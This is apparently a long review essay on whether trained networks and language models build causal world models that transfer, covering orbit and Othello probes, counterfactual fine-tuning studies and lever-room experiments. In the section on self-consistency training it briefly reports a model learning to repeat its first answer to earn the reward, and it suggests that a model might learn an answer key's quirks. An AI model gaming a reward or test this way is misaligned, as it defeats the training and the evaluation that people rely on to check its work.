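A model that had learned the two places would score 1 for respecting state but only 0.5 for distinguishing it, because random labelling gives both places the same label half the time. The published scores use a different scale, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An appendix describes this scale in reverse, but the results make sense only if 1 is perfect. The model in the example would score 0.5 on both measures if coin-flip predictions count as 0 for respecting state and constant predictions count as 0 for distinguishing it.

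Both scores are needed. A model that always predicts 0 respects state perfectly but does not distinguish between states. Before rescaling, a model whose prediction for each input is a coin flip gets 0.5 for distinguishing state, the same as a model that has learned the two places.

### Orbits without forces

The main experiment repeats a step in the history of physics. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton explained those shapes with forces, which also let physicists answer questions unrelated to orbits. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets circling a star and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had predicted that the planet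 would stay still.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers replaced the probe's 0-or-1 labels with simple functions of this state, the model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The model also predicted forces poorly when the researchers fine-tuned it on the true force vectors at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system's planets and tested it on the remaining points. With the same data, a simple method that looked up the two examples with the most similar true states predicted the forces well.

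They then fine-tuned the model, mostly on 9,000 other solar systems, to predict the strength of the force, and searched for a short formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain r. When the researchers applied the same procedure to the look-up method, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

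Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it "constructs different laws for each sample". The evidence for this is weak, though it would be a dramatic case of inconsistency across domains if true. The samples, which the paper calls galaxies, are five random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned model made all the predictions. There is no reason for its behaviour to differ systematically between random draws. More likely, its predictions were so far from any simple formula that many formulas fitted about equally badly, and small differences between the draws determined which fitted best.

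The formula search worked on the look-up method's good predictions, but it may still give unstable answers on bad ones. A better control would add random noise to correct forces until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, then check whether the search still returned one formula. The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that a model can predict orbits almost perfectly and still be bad at predicting forces from a few examples.

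Another problem is that planets in these simulations are so much lighter than their star that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path. The force on the planet is proportional to that mass, so no one could work out the strength of the force from the path alone. The look-up method had the masses, but the transformer had to infer them from positions.

The researchers partly dealt with this by including the true force at two points on each test orbit, after which only the distance changes. In the experiment on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that mass did not matter, and the model still failed. It also failed in simulations of two bodies with similar masses, where the formula search returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r). That formula is also wrong, although it does make the force weaker at greater distances.

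### States with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello and to a line of up to five positions, which they call a lattice. An agent on the line can step left, step right or stay, but can't step off either end. They compared transformers, which look back over the whole sequence, with four kinds of network that carry forward a fixed-size memory (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2). After training, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

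| Network | Line of five: respecting state | Line of five: distinguishing state | Othello: respecting state | Othello: distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the line task, scores fell as the number of positions rose from two to five, and the transformer did worst. In Othello, a transformer that had seen no games before fine-tuning scored 0.71 for respecting state, compared with 0.70 for the one already trained on games.

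The researchers suspected that the networks grouped states with the same legal next moves. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, while positions 1 and 5 each forbid one. Many different Othello boards also share a set of legal moves. The probe supported this for every network in both worlds. For the Othello transformer, the score for distinguishing state was 0.46 when two boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves.

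Grouping states by their legal next moves makes sense when the training task is only to predict the next move. But a network that could not tell position 2 from position 4 would soon make a mistake, since two steps to the left are legal from 4 but not from 2. An LSTM can't look back at earlier moves, so it has to keep that difference in its memory. Even so, it distinguished states with the same legal moves less well than states with different ones (0.87 against 0.95). For this network at least, the lower score probably means that fine-tuning made less use of a difference the network already represented. A transformer could work out afresh at each step whether the agent is at an end, which may be why it did worse.

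### A bag of heuristics

Another explanation is that such networks learn a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that together usually give the right answer. On the line of five positions, one rule might be that left is illegal after four steps to the left in a row, and another that left is legal immediately after a step to the right. Both rules are always correct, and neither requires knowing the agent's position. A network with enough of these rules could predict legal moves very well but be unable to determine which half of the line the agent is on.

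Vafa and colleagues cite two studies of networks' internal computations that found something similar, one on Othello by the pseudonymous jylin04 and others, and one on arithmetic by Nikankin and others.

Such rules need not lead to contradictions. Kenneth Li and others' model of generated Othello games passed almost every compression test, so its rules, whatever they are, agree nearly everywhere in the world it was trained on. Problems arise with new tasks, or with inputs that the rules don't cover. If language models learn about medicine and marketing in this way, we should expect contradictions mainly in their answers to unusual questions, where fewer rules apply.

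### What fine-tuning may fail to reveal

A low score on the probe could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that a small amount of fine-tuning did not bring it out. The scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples instead of 100, the Othello transformer's score for respecting state was 0.86 and its score for distinguishing state was 0.36. With 500, they were 0.58 and 0.85.

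Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the true strength of the force at 10 of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor. These models can almost certainly state Newton's law of gravitation when asked, so they probably had the knowledge but failed to transfer it.

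The new Othello tasks are another reason for caution. The researchers trained networks to judge which player had more pieces on the board, which half of the board held more black pieces, and whether black had more pieces along the edge. Pretraining the transformer to predict moves raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% on the first task and from 86% to 97% on the second. So the network had learned a good deal about the board that it could use in new tasks, despite its unimpressive scores on the probe.

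In the paper's tables, networks with better probe scores tended to do worse on these tasks, though the paper claims they did better. It combines the two scores into one ratio, respecting state divided by one minus distinguishing state, and reports the ratio's correlations with accuracy without their signs. Recalculated from the tables, the correlations are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, which match the published sizes.

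An RNN with no earlier training is largely responsible. Its distinguishing score was 0.99 and its respecting score only 0.23, similar to the scores of a model that guesses at random. That gave it by far the best ratio, about 23, although it was among the worst at the new tasks. Each score may still measure something useful on its own, but the paper does not establish that they predict transfer.

### From Kepler to Newton

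Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed on forces because of its design. Instead of giving the original model coordinates as numbers, its designers divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol. Before training, the network represents neighbouring bins no more similarly than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. In the trained model, they found that the best linear reading of the symbols recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Under that reading, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

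They argue that a network that represents space so poorly can't work out distances, let alone forces. This argument is incomplete because the model predicted positions extremely well, and they acknowledge that it may have stored them in a form that a linear probe misses.

In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, they measured how the error in this reading depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

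1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and undoing that increase takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins reduces the error but makes the predictions coarser.

Liu and colleagues changed the setup by giving the transformer coordinates as plain numbers, adding random noise to the past positions during training, and limiting how many past positions it could use. Without the noise, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into its sun or flew away. This buildup of errors may be why Vafa and colleagues found that plain numbers worked less well than bins.

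The first two changes improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's forces. With 100 past positions available, a linear readout of the network's internal activity recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9, and the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The network seems to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, as Kepler did.

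When Liu and colleagues let the network use only the two most recent positions, the results reversed. The R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Newton's laws explain why. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199) at the next step. The star's pull changes this by (−1, 0) × 0.2², which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A network that is given only two positions can't fit a curve to a long history, so it has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration.

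The restriction therefore nearly builds in the answer. Two positions are enough to predict the next one only because every star in these simulations has the same mass. In the original experiment, the stars ranged from half to five times the mass of the sun, so the same two positions could lead to different next positions. A network would need at least one more position to work out how strongly the star pulls.

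The result still changes the explanation of the original failure. Transformers can represent forces, but training rewards accurate positions, and a network given a long history can predict those by fitting an ellipse instead. This method is also better for long-range predictions, which Liu and colleagues found were more accurate in networks with more past positions, probably because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. So more of the same training would not necessarily push a network from Kepler's description to Newton's.

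The two descriptions would lead to different predictions after an intervention. If a rocket nudged a planet onto a new orbit, a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from the old and new orbits, while a force-based network that uses two positions would be right again after two steps. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to work better in unfamiliar situations of this kind, but describe this as speculation.

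They also measured something different from what the paper they were answering had measured. A linear probe can show that the force is present in a network's activity, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would use the force after a little fine-tuning. The network with two past positions might pass or fail that test. The problem with bins also doesn't explain the results for Othello and the line of five positions, where the moves are already separate symbols.

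## Fine-tuning language models on causal tasks and measuring transfer

Unlike networks trained from scratch on maps or orbits, a language model has already been trained on text about medicine, economics and programming, so researchers can teach it a causal skill in one domain and check whether the skill appears in another. The two main ways to teach the skill are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

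### Counterfactual questions about computer programs

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on questions about short programs, each with a visible input x and at least one hidden number r. When x is above 15, one program returns x + r if r is below 5 and x × r otherwise. When x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose this program returned 23 for x = 20, and the question is what it would have returned for x = 10 with the same r. The hidden number must be 3, since no whole number times 20 is 23, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7.

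The hard part of a counterfactual question like this is inferring the hidden number from the past run. When the question included the hidden numbers, o4-mini was nearly perfect, but its answers were completely correct only 42% of the time when it had to infer three of them.

Vashishtha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on programs that all used simple if-else rules. The supervised models learned from solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model, while reinforcement learning rewarded only completely correct answers. The held-out programs were longer, had three hidden numbers, or used while loops, which repeat a step until some condition fails. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers.

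| Model and training | Simple if-else (the training type) | Longer if-else | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 5.3 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B, supervised | 44.4 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement | 20.2 | 39.6 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| 3B, before training | 11.8 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 3B, supervised | 53.2 | 34.7 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| 3B, reinforcement | 55.2 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 10.5 |
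| 7B, before training | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| 7B, supervised | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| 7B, reinforcement | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

Supervised training added 39 to 45 percentage points on the familiar type of program. It also raised accuracy on unfamiliar types, though by less, except on while loops in the two larger models, where accuracy fell by about a point or less. For code, the claim in the paper's abstract that supervised training lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks is therefore true only of those while-loop results.

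The 3B model gives the fairest comparison, because the two methods taught it the original task about equally well. Reinforcement learning was still ahead by 5 points on longer programs, 14 on three hidden numbers and 8 on loops. But neither method taught these models to handle loops. The best score on loops was 10.5%, compared with 63% for the larger model that wrote the solutions used for supervised training.

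Vashishtha and colleagues also tested the models on word problems. In one, Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unknown service fee per tray, for a total of $353.88. The task is to find what 11 trays would have cost. The discounted trays cost $350.88, so the fees come to $3, or $0.50 per tray, and 11 trays would have cost $643.28 + $5.50 = $648.78. Before training, the three models solved 9%, 22% and 39% of such problems. Reinforcement learning on code raised accuracy at all three sizes, with larger gains in the larger models, but supervised training on code did not help.

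Some of the gain on code may come from learning how the test is scored. The printed test questions don't include the range of values the hidden numbers can take, although the set of correct answers can depend on it. A model rewarded for matching the answer key exactly could learn which range the answer key is based on. That can't explain the gain on word problems, which have a single answer.

The researchers also had o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning. The models trained by reinforcement learning scored highest for planning, meaning they worked backwards to the hidden number and then forwards to the new result. On loops and multiple hidden numbers, their main problem was faulty calculation. The planning score partly measures style, though, because the grading instructions gave the lowest score to solutions that began by trying every possible hidden number, a method that is slow but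 can be correct.

### Causal programs with meaningless names

Supervised fine-tuning did transfer in another experiment, where the model learned from its own correct solutions. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had GPT-5 write structural causal models as Python programs, adding variables with meaningless four-letter names one at a time, up to ten. Changing a variable and running the program gives the right answer to a causal question about that change, so the programs can supply as many labelled questions as needed.

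The researchers had Qwen2.5-3B answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals in the smallest programs, fine-tuned it only on its solutions with correct answers, and repeated the process with larger programs. They then tested it on new programs with meaningless names and on medical programs, a subject absent from training. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right value for every variable the model had to predict, which was usually all of them.

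| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, untrained | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Training added 24 points on programs with meaningless names and 13 on programs with medical names, so about half of the gain carried over. All the untrained models did better on the medical programs, but the trained model scored 8 points lower on them than on the others. If the medical programs were simply easier, a model that had learned a skill independent of subject should still have done better on them. Part of what the model learned therefore seems specific to the programs with meaningless names. The two sets contain different programs, so we can't tell from the gap how much of this is due to the names themselves.

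The skill also transferred from code to English. On medical systems described in ordinary English, a model trained on code with meaningless names did better than one trained on English descriptions with meaningless names. A model trained on the code first and then the descriptions did best. Astorga and colleagues also found gains on causal questions that other researchers had built from school mathematics problems and three small textbook networks. They caution that these results don't guarantee the model has learned causal mechanisms that hold everywhere.

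Using this method for a real domain requires a correct program of that domain. Qwen2.5-7B successfully converted a scoring system for strokes into a program in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step, and in 20 of 100 when it wrote the whole program at once. Training on a faulty program would teach the model to give confident answers based on the wrong causal structure.

### Rules that the model has to remember

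In both studies, the question contains the causal rules. A doctor asking about a treatment usually can't attach a program that describes the patient, so a model also needs to use rules it learned earlier. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* tests this ability in an artificial world where a known rule makes each variable true or false. The researchers fine-tune language models on text describing observations from this world, then ask them for simple predictions and for answers about observations and interventions.

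The models learned individual rules and coped with a change in how often different situations occurred if the training data included some examples of the change. But they struggled to combine rules into chains they had not seen, to handle scenarios with a new structure, and to use what they learned from one type of task in a related one. For example, a model might correctly answer that a switch starts a pump and that the pump fills a tank, but still be wrong about what the switch does to the tank.

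The paper concludes that the models have local causal information but no accurate causal model of the whole world. This fits the idea of local world models, but poor performance on new chains need not reflect a permanent limit. Other researchers have trained small transformers from scratch on thousands of linked facts and many examples of two facts combined, until the networks could combine pairs they had never seen together. Training on examples of combined rules may therefore matter as much as training on the rules themselves.

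### Premises that conflict with memory

A model often has to combine a rule in the prompt with facts it learned in training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tests this ability in GPT-4o, GPT-5 with reasoning on, and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 160 examples with written reasoning. The questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing scores about 50%.

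| What the premise does | Example | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known fact | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds a new fact | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts a known fact | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cactuses grow? | About 50% | Slightly higher |
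| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 | Higher than GPT-4o without fine-tuning |

Fine-tuning helped most when the premise added new information and had little effect when the premise contradicted the model's existing knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, fine-tuning lowered accuracy when the premise was irrelevant.

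The result for contradictory premises is weaker evidence than it looks. The expected answer about cactuses is presumably yes, because under the premise, rain makes deserts expand, and cactuses grow in deserts. But a reader could object that heavy rain would still rot the cactuses. The standard prompt also included the instruction to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", which encourages models to use remembered facts. Some of the errors may therefore come from reasonable readings of an unclear question, and it would be useful to know how people answer it.

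To study the cause, Yamin and colleagues used the small transformers that had learned to combine pairs of facts. They fine-tuned them on questions with a changed fact, of three kinds:

- If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak in Paris?
- If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?
- If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?

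The real training data used invented symbols. The networks first learned to repeat the last item in the premise, which answers the second question correctly (Italy) but not the others (Spain and Canada). They could use a premise but couldn't tell when to use it. Their accuracy on irrelevant premises never became high, although these made up a third of the fine-tuning data.

Ordinary forgetting during fine-tuning doesn't seem to be the reason. When the researchers fine-tuned the same networks to write out the steps between two memorized facts, accuracy reached 100%. When they mixed the changed-fact questions into the original training instead of adding them later, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest kind. Commercial models seem to make the opposite mistake and rely too much on memorized facts. Yamin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because companies train these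 models to be factual, which would discourage them from accepting false premises.

### Observations that drown out interventions

In the experiments so far, the causal rules are stated. A model may instead have to infer an effect from data, which may include both experiments and misleading observations. Xun (2026) studied this in *Evidence-Type Competition*, using small models (25.7 million parameters) trained from scratch on simulated worlds. In each of the 50 test worlds, raising X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes Y tend to be low when X is high, as in the hospital problem when severity is missing from the records.

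Each prompt contains a few records from one world, some from observations and others from interventions on X. The model predicts Y for five chosen values of X. Its answer is classed as correct if the predictions rise with X by more than a small threshold, reversed if they fall by more than that threshold, and flat otherwise. To reduce noise, Xun averaged the predictions over eight sets of records.

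| Records in the prompts | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Four observations and two interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Each record is a single noisy result, so even a model that read the interventions perfectly would get the direction wrong about 9% of the time. Noise alone would produce about as many reversals as the four in the last row.

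The rows come from three separately trained models, so the figures don't mean that one model fell from 41 correct answers to 18. The interventions-only model produced unreadable output when Xun tried adding observations to its prompts. Changing the mixed model's prompts gives better evidence. With the observations removed, it was right in 7 of 9 worlds. In another test, with 37 worlds and four interventions in each prompt, it was right in 31 worlds with one observation, 22 with two and 17 with four. Replacing the numbers in the observations with zeros raised its correct answers from 16 to 25 in a test with 33 worlds.

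Xun concludes that the model has learned to read interventions and that observations in the prompt suppress this ability. But the model may instead have learned to predict a rise by default, because raising X raised Y in every training world. Always predicting a rise would give the right answer in all 50 test worlds without reading the prompt. Removing the observations may have partly restored this default.

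Xun found strong signs that the models predict a rise by default when tested on causal graphs and probabilities taken from CLadder. In 27 worlds where the true effect was negative, the interventions-only model predicted a clearly positive effect in 24 and the mixed model in 25. Xun then retrained both kinds of model on worlds where the direction varied. In new worlds of the same type, the interventions-only model's predictions changed with X by 74% of the true amount on average, so it could read the direction. The mixed model's average was close to zero. The claim that the mixed model has a hidden ability therefore seems to depend on the original worlds, where the right direction was always up. Both retrained models still tended to predict a rise on CLadder's graphs.

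The result was less clear for models with 0.93 billion parameters. The mixed model was right in 12 of the 44 worlds where its output was readable, and the interventions-only model was right in 14 of 50. The mixed model still reversed the direction more often, in 32% of worlds compared with 6%, but most of the interventions-only model's predictions were flat.

Most pairs of variables in these worlds have no hidden common cause, so following the observations usually works. Training therefore rewards the model for this strategy, even though it fails when there is a hidden common cause, which is when interventions matter most.

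### Training a model to agree with itself

All these methods need correct answers, which nobody has for most real counterfactual questions. *Better Think Thrice* proposes double counterfactual consistency, a check that doesn't need them. The model answers a question, changes one of its conditions and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. For example, a shop that sells 5 boxes of 6 eggs sells 30 eggs. If each box held 10, it would sell 50. Changing the number per box back to 6 should give 30 again.

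Contrary to the paper's argument, a model can pass this check without getting the middle answer right. A model that answers 30, 47 and 30 passes, and so does one that ignores the change and answers 30 every time. All three answers also appear in the same text, so the model can copy the first.

The check can still be useful as a filter. The researchers had six small and medium-sized open models retry until their first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. They also used agreement as a reward in reinforcement learning. Both methods generally improved accuracy on school mathematics problems with an inserted condition or irrelevant detail, though worked examples in the prompt hurt the Qwen models on problems with irrelevant detail. On altered programming questions, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. On ordinary school mathematics, the methods gave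 little or no gain over worked examples.

These results do not show transfer between domains, because the researchers trained on the test questions, without the answers, and did not test whether training on mathematics improved programming. They also found that a model could learn to repeat its first answer to earn the reward, so they had to stop training early.

The same idea could work across domains if a model had to restate the hospital question as the magazine question and give the same answer to both. This would directly reward consistency but not correctness, and it would need a separate check that the restated question keeps the causal structure.

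### Why the results differ

The studies put the causal information in different places and tested different kinds of change.

| Study | Source of the causal rules | What the model learned from | Largest change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vashishtha and colleagues | Prompt | A larger model's solutions, or rewards for its own | From code to word problems |
| Astorga and colleagues | Prompt | Its own correct solutions | From meaningless code to medical descriptions |
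| *Controlled Synthetic Worlds* | Memory | Text describing observations | New chains, scenarios and related tasks |
| Yamin and colleagues | Prompt and memory | Examples with changed facts | Premises that contradict memory or don't matter |
| Xun | Inferred from data in the prompt | Simulated records | CLadder's graphs |
| *Better Think Thrice* | Prompt | Agreement between its own answers | None |

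Transfer was most successful when the prompt stated the rules. The model then needs a general procedure for applying them, which can be the same for vaccines and for meaningless words. When the prompt leaves the rules out, the model must also recall the right ones and decide whether they apply. A model could therefore improve a great deal on causal programs and still contradict itself about a hospital and a magazine if the prompt doesn't explain how either one works.

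The difference between supervised and reinforcement learning may have more to do with whose solutions the model learns from. In Vashishtha and colleagues' supervised version, a 3B model imitated one about ten times larger, and its skill did not carry over to word problems. Astorga and colleagues retrained the same 3B model on its own correct solutions after discarding the wrong ones, and its skill carried over to mathematics problems and medical text. This method is close to a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer none.

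Imitation might transfer badly because a small model copies the form of a solution without being able to carry it out reliably. Vashishtha and colleagues saw some evidence of this. On harder problems, their supervised models often resorted to habits such as assuming an arbitrary value for the hidden number. But the second group's tests may also have been easier. Its medical programs were built the same way as the training programs, and no change between them was as large as the one from if-else rules to loops. An experiment that trained one model on the same programs in all three ways, then tested it on both renamed programs and new program structures, would show which explanation is right.

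Yamin and colleagues and Xun also seem to disagree about whether adding causal examples to the original training is enough. It worked almost perfectly for Yamin and colleagues' small networks. But when Xun raised the share of interventional training examples from zero to 100% in an early experiment on ten worlds, direction did not steadily improve. Differences in the prompts explain much of the disagreement. Yamin and colleagues' networks had all the necessary information in the premise and their memory, whereas Xun's prompts in that experiment contained only observations, and a few observations can't reveal a hidden common cause. More causal training data can't supply information that is missing from both the prompt and the model's memory.

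## Agents that must find and reuse a causal structure

When neither the prompt nor a model's memory contains a causal fact, an agent can sometimes discover it by acting, for example by pushing a lever and seeing what moves. Once it has learned how one room works, it should need less exploration in another room that works the same way, even if the levers are in different places.

### A room with seven levers

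In *Human Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018) tested this with OpenLock, a virtual escape room. The player controls a robot arm surrounded by seven levers and a locked door. In the harder rooms, four grey levers work the lock and three white ones never move, but nobody tells the player this. Each attempt allows three actions before the room resets. Opening the door takes one, so a solution consists of moving two levers and then opening the door. The player has 30 attempts to find all three solutions.

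In a common cause room, one lever releases the other three, and any of those three unlocks the door. In a common effect room, any of three levers releases the fourth, and only the fourth unlocks the door.

Suppose the grey levers in a common cause room are at the top, left, right and bottom, and the bottom one has to come first. A player who knows that only grey levers matter pushes top, left and right, and nothing moves, so the player can infer that the bottom lever comes first. In the next attempt, the player pushes the bottom lever, which releases the others. The player then pushes the top lever, which unlocks the door, and opens it. The other two solutions are bottom–left and bottom–right. In a common effect room where the bottom lever comes last, the solutions would be top–bottom, left–bottom and right–bottom. Pushing top and then left would move both levers but leave the door locked.

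### What people and reinforcement learning agents carried over

In the 2018 experiment, 240 students played. Of these, 80 played only rooms with four working levers. The other 160 first played six simpler rooms with three working levers, then one room with four. The last room had the same structure as the earlier ones for half of these 160 players and the other structure for the rest. Players needed fewer attempts when the structure stayed the same. Both halves had practised equally with the levers, so this is good evidence that people reuse causal structure. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from the right expectation helping and how much from the wrong one hindering.

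Reinforcement learning agents did far worse. In *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2019), Edmonds, Ma and colleagues trained agents with six standard algorithms, giving them up to 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the set of rooms. Three of the algorithms learned to solve four-lever rooms from scratch. But agents trained first on three-lever rooms did worse in four-lever rooms than agents with no earlier training, except for one algorithm on common cause rooms.

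The same paper describes an agent that did reuse structure. It starts with three templates (a simple chain, a common cause and a common effect) and records which of them fitted earlier rooms. It also records which colours, positions and actions tend to make something move, and picks the action that looks most promising on both counts. Like the students, this agent needed only one pass through the rooms and 30 attempts in each. In common effect rooms it did better after training on the same structure than on the other one, but in common cause rooms the difference was not significant. Its designers supplied the templates, so it only had to work out which one applied and where each lever belonged, which is easier than discovering that such structures exist.

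### Language models in the same rooms

In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested four language models from late 2025 in rooms with four working levers. The models read text descriptions of the room and the result of each action. In the first experiment, they started with no information about earlier rooms. In the second, the prompt listed all three solutions to another room with the same structure but a different arrangement of levers. The table shows the average number of attempts needed to find every solution, alongside the 2018 results for people.

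| Player | First experiment | With earlier experience or solutions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | −33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | −19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.74 | 12.92 | −17.9% (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | −10.5% (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | +10.5% (not significant) |

Three of the models beat people in the first experiment, and DeepSeek did roughly as well as people. People found all the solutions 65% of the time, while Gemini always did. The models generally did worse with images. When GPT-5.2 had only images, it solved 39% of common cause rooms and 10% of common effect rooms, but Gemini still solved every room.

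Earlier experience also helped people sooner than it helped the models. People with that experience found their first solution in 4.99 attempts instead of 8.97, while no model found its first solution significantly faster. Gemini improved at the second solution, which took 1.13 further attempts instead of 3.30, and DeepSeek also found its second solution sooner. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people apply an abstract causal structure as soon as they enter a room, whereas the models have to find a solution before they can connect the structure to the new levers. They describe the gap between people and current AI as qualitative.

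### What the first solution can reveal

There is a problem with that conclusion, because knowing the structure hardly helps with the first solution. Imagine a perfect player who knows which four levers work and that the room has one of the two structures, but not which one. There are 12 ordered pairs of levers, and 3 of them are solutions in either kind of room, so the first pair has a 1 in 4 chance of working. If it fails, the player can spend the third action on another lever. The results then always reveal a solution for the next attempt. On average, the first solution takes

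0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75 attempts.

Telling this player the structure in advance leaves the average at 1.75, because the player still has to find out which lever does what. The information can help only with the second solution. Suppose top–left opens the door on the first attempt. A player who knows the structure then knows to keep the top lever and change the second one in a common cause room, or to keep the left lever and change the first in a common effect room. So a perfect user of abstract structure would also show no gain at the first solution and a gain at the second, as Gemini did. Gemini needed 1.13 attempts for the second solution, close to the minimum of 1.

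A familiar pattern might help real players, who are imperfect, search more sensibly from the beginning, but practice with the game could explain much of the transfer group's faster start. These people had already played six rooms, which gave them plenty of time to learn that white levers never move, that pulling is never necessary and that the door takes up one of the three actions. Knowing this would help even in a room with a different structure. The baseline figure probably comes from people's first room, when they knew none of it.

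The models had no such practice. They read a list of solutions that someone else had found, and to get the list's full value they had to recognise that the order of the levers mattered and their positions did not. In other ways their task was easier, because their prompts included a full history of their actions and the results, whereas people saw only the number of solutions and attempts remaining and had to remember the rest. The 2018 researchers dropped 15 people who never completed a room, which makes the human averages look better.

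Percentages also exaggerate the difference between people and Gemini, because Gemini needed 9.08 attempts without any help, fewer than the 13.85 people needed with experience. A perfect player who knows the structure and the working levers needs 3.75 attempts on average to find all three solutions. Of their attempts beyond that number, people eliminated about 40% and Gemini about 33%. Claude's result is too imprecise to show whether it gained nothing or as much as people did. GPT-5.2 is the clearest failure, since it had plenty of room to improve but showed no sign of improvement.

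A fairer experiment would let models play six simpler rooms themselves, then give them a harder room with either the same causal structure or the other one. The 2018 experiment did this with people, but Xiang and colleagues never gave the models solutions from a room with the wrong structure. Without that condition, we can't tell whether Gemini used the structure or just picked up general hints about what solutions look like. Including it would also test for over-transfer, since a model that had played common-cause rooms might keep trying to reuse the first lever when it should reuse the second.

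### Which structure is harder

Xiang and colleagues also report that each model, unlike people, did better on one structure than the other. GPT-5.2 solved every common cause room but only 67% of common effect rooms, while Claude solved 68% of common cause rooms and 87% of common effect rooms. The researchers take this as a sign that the models rely on habits learned from their training text.

People seem to find common effect harder too. In the 2018 experiment, they needed more attempts for it in the last of the five baseline rooms and in the room that followed the simpler ones. In the data that Xiang and colleagues use, people also averaged more attempts for common effect (22.0) than for common cause (19.4). That gap is larger than Gemini's (10.0 against 8.1), but people varied so much that it was not statistically significant. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the feedback is clearer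 in common cause rooms, because once one lever has moved, any other grey lever will unlock the door, while in common effect rooms the second lever can move and still be the wrong one.

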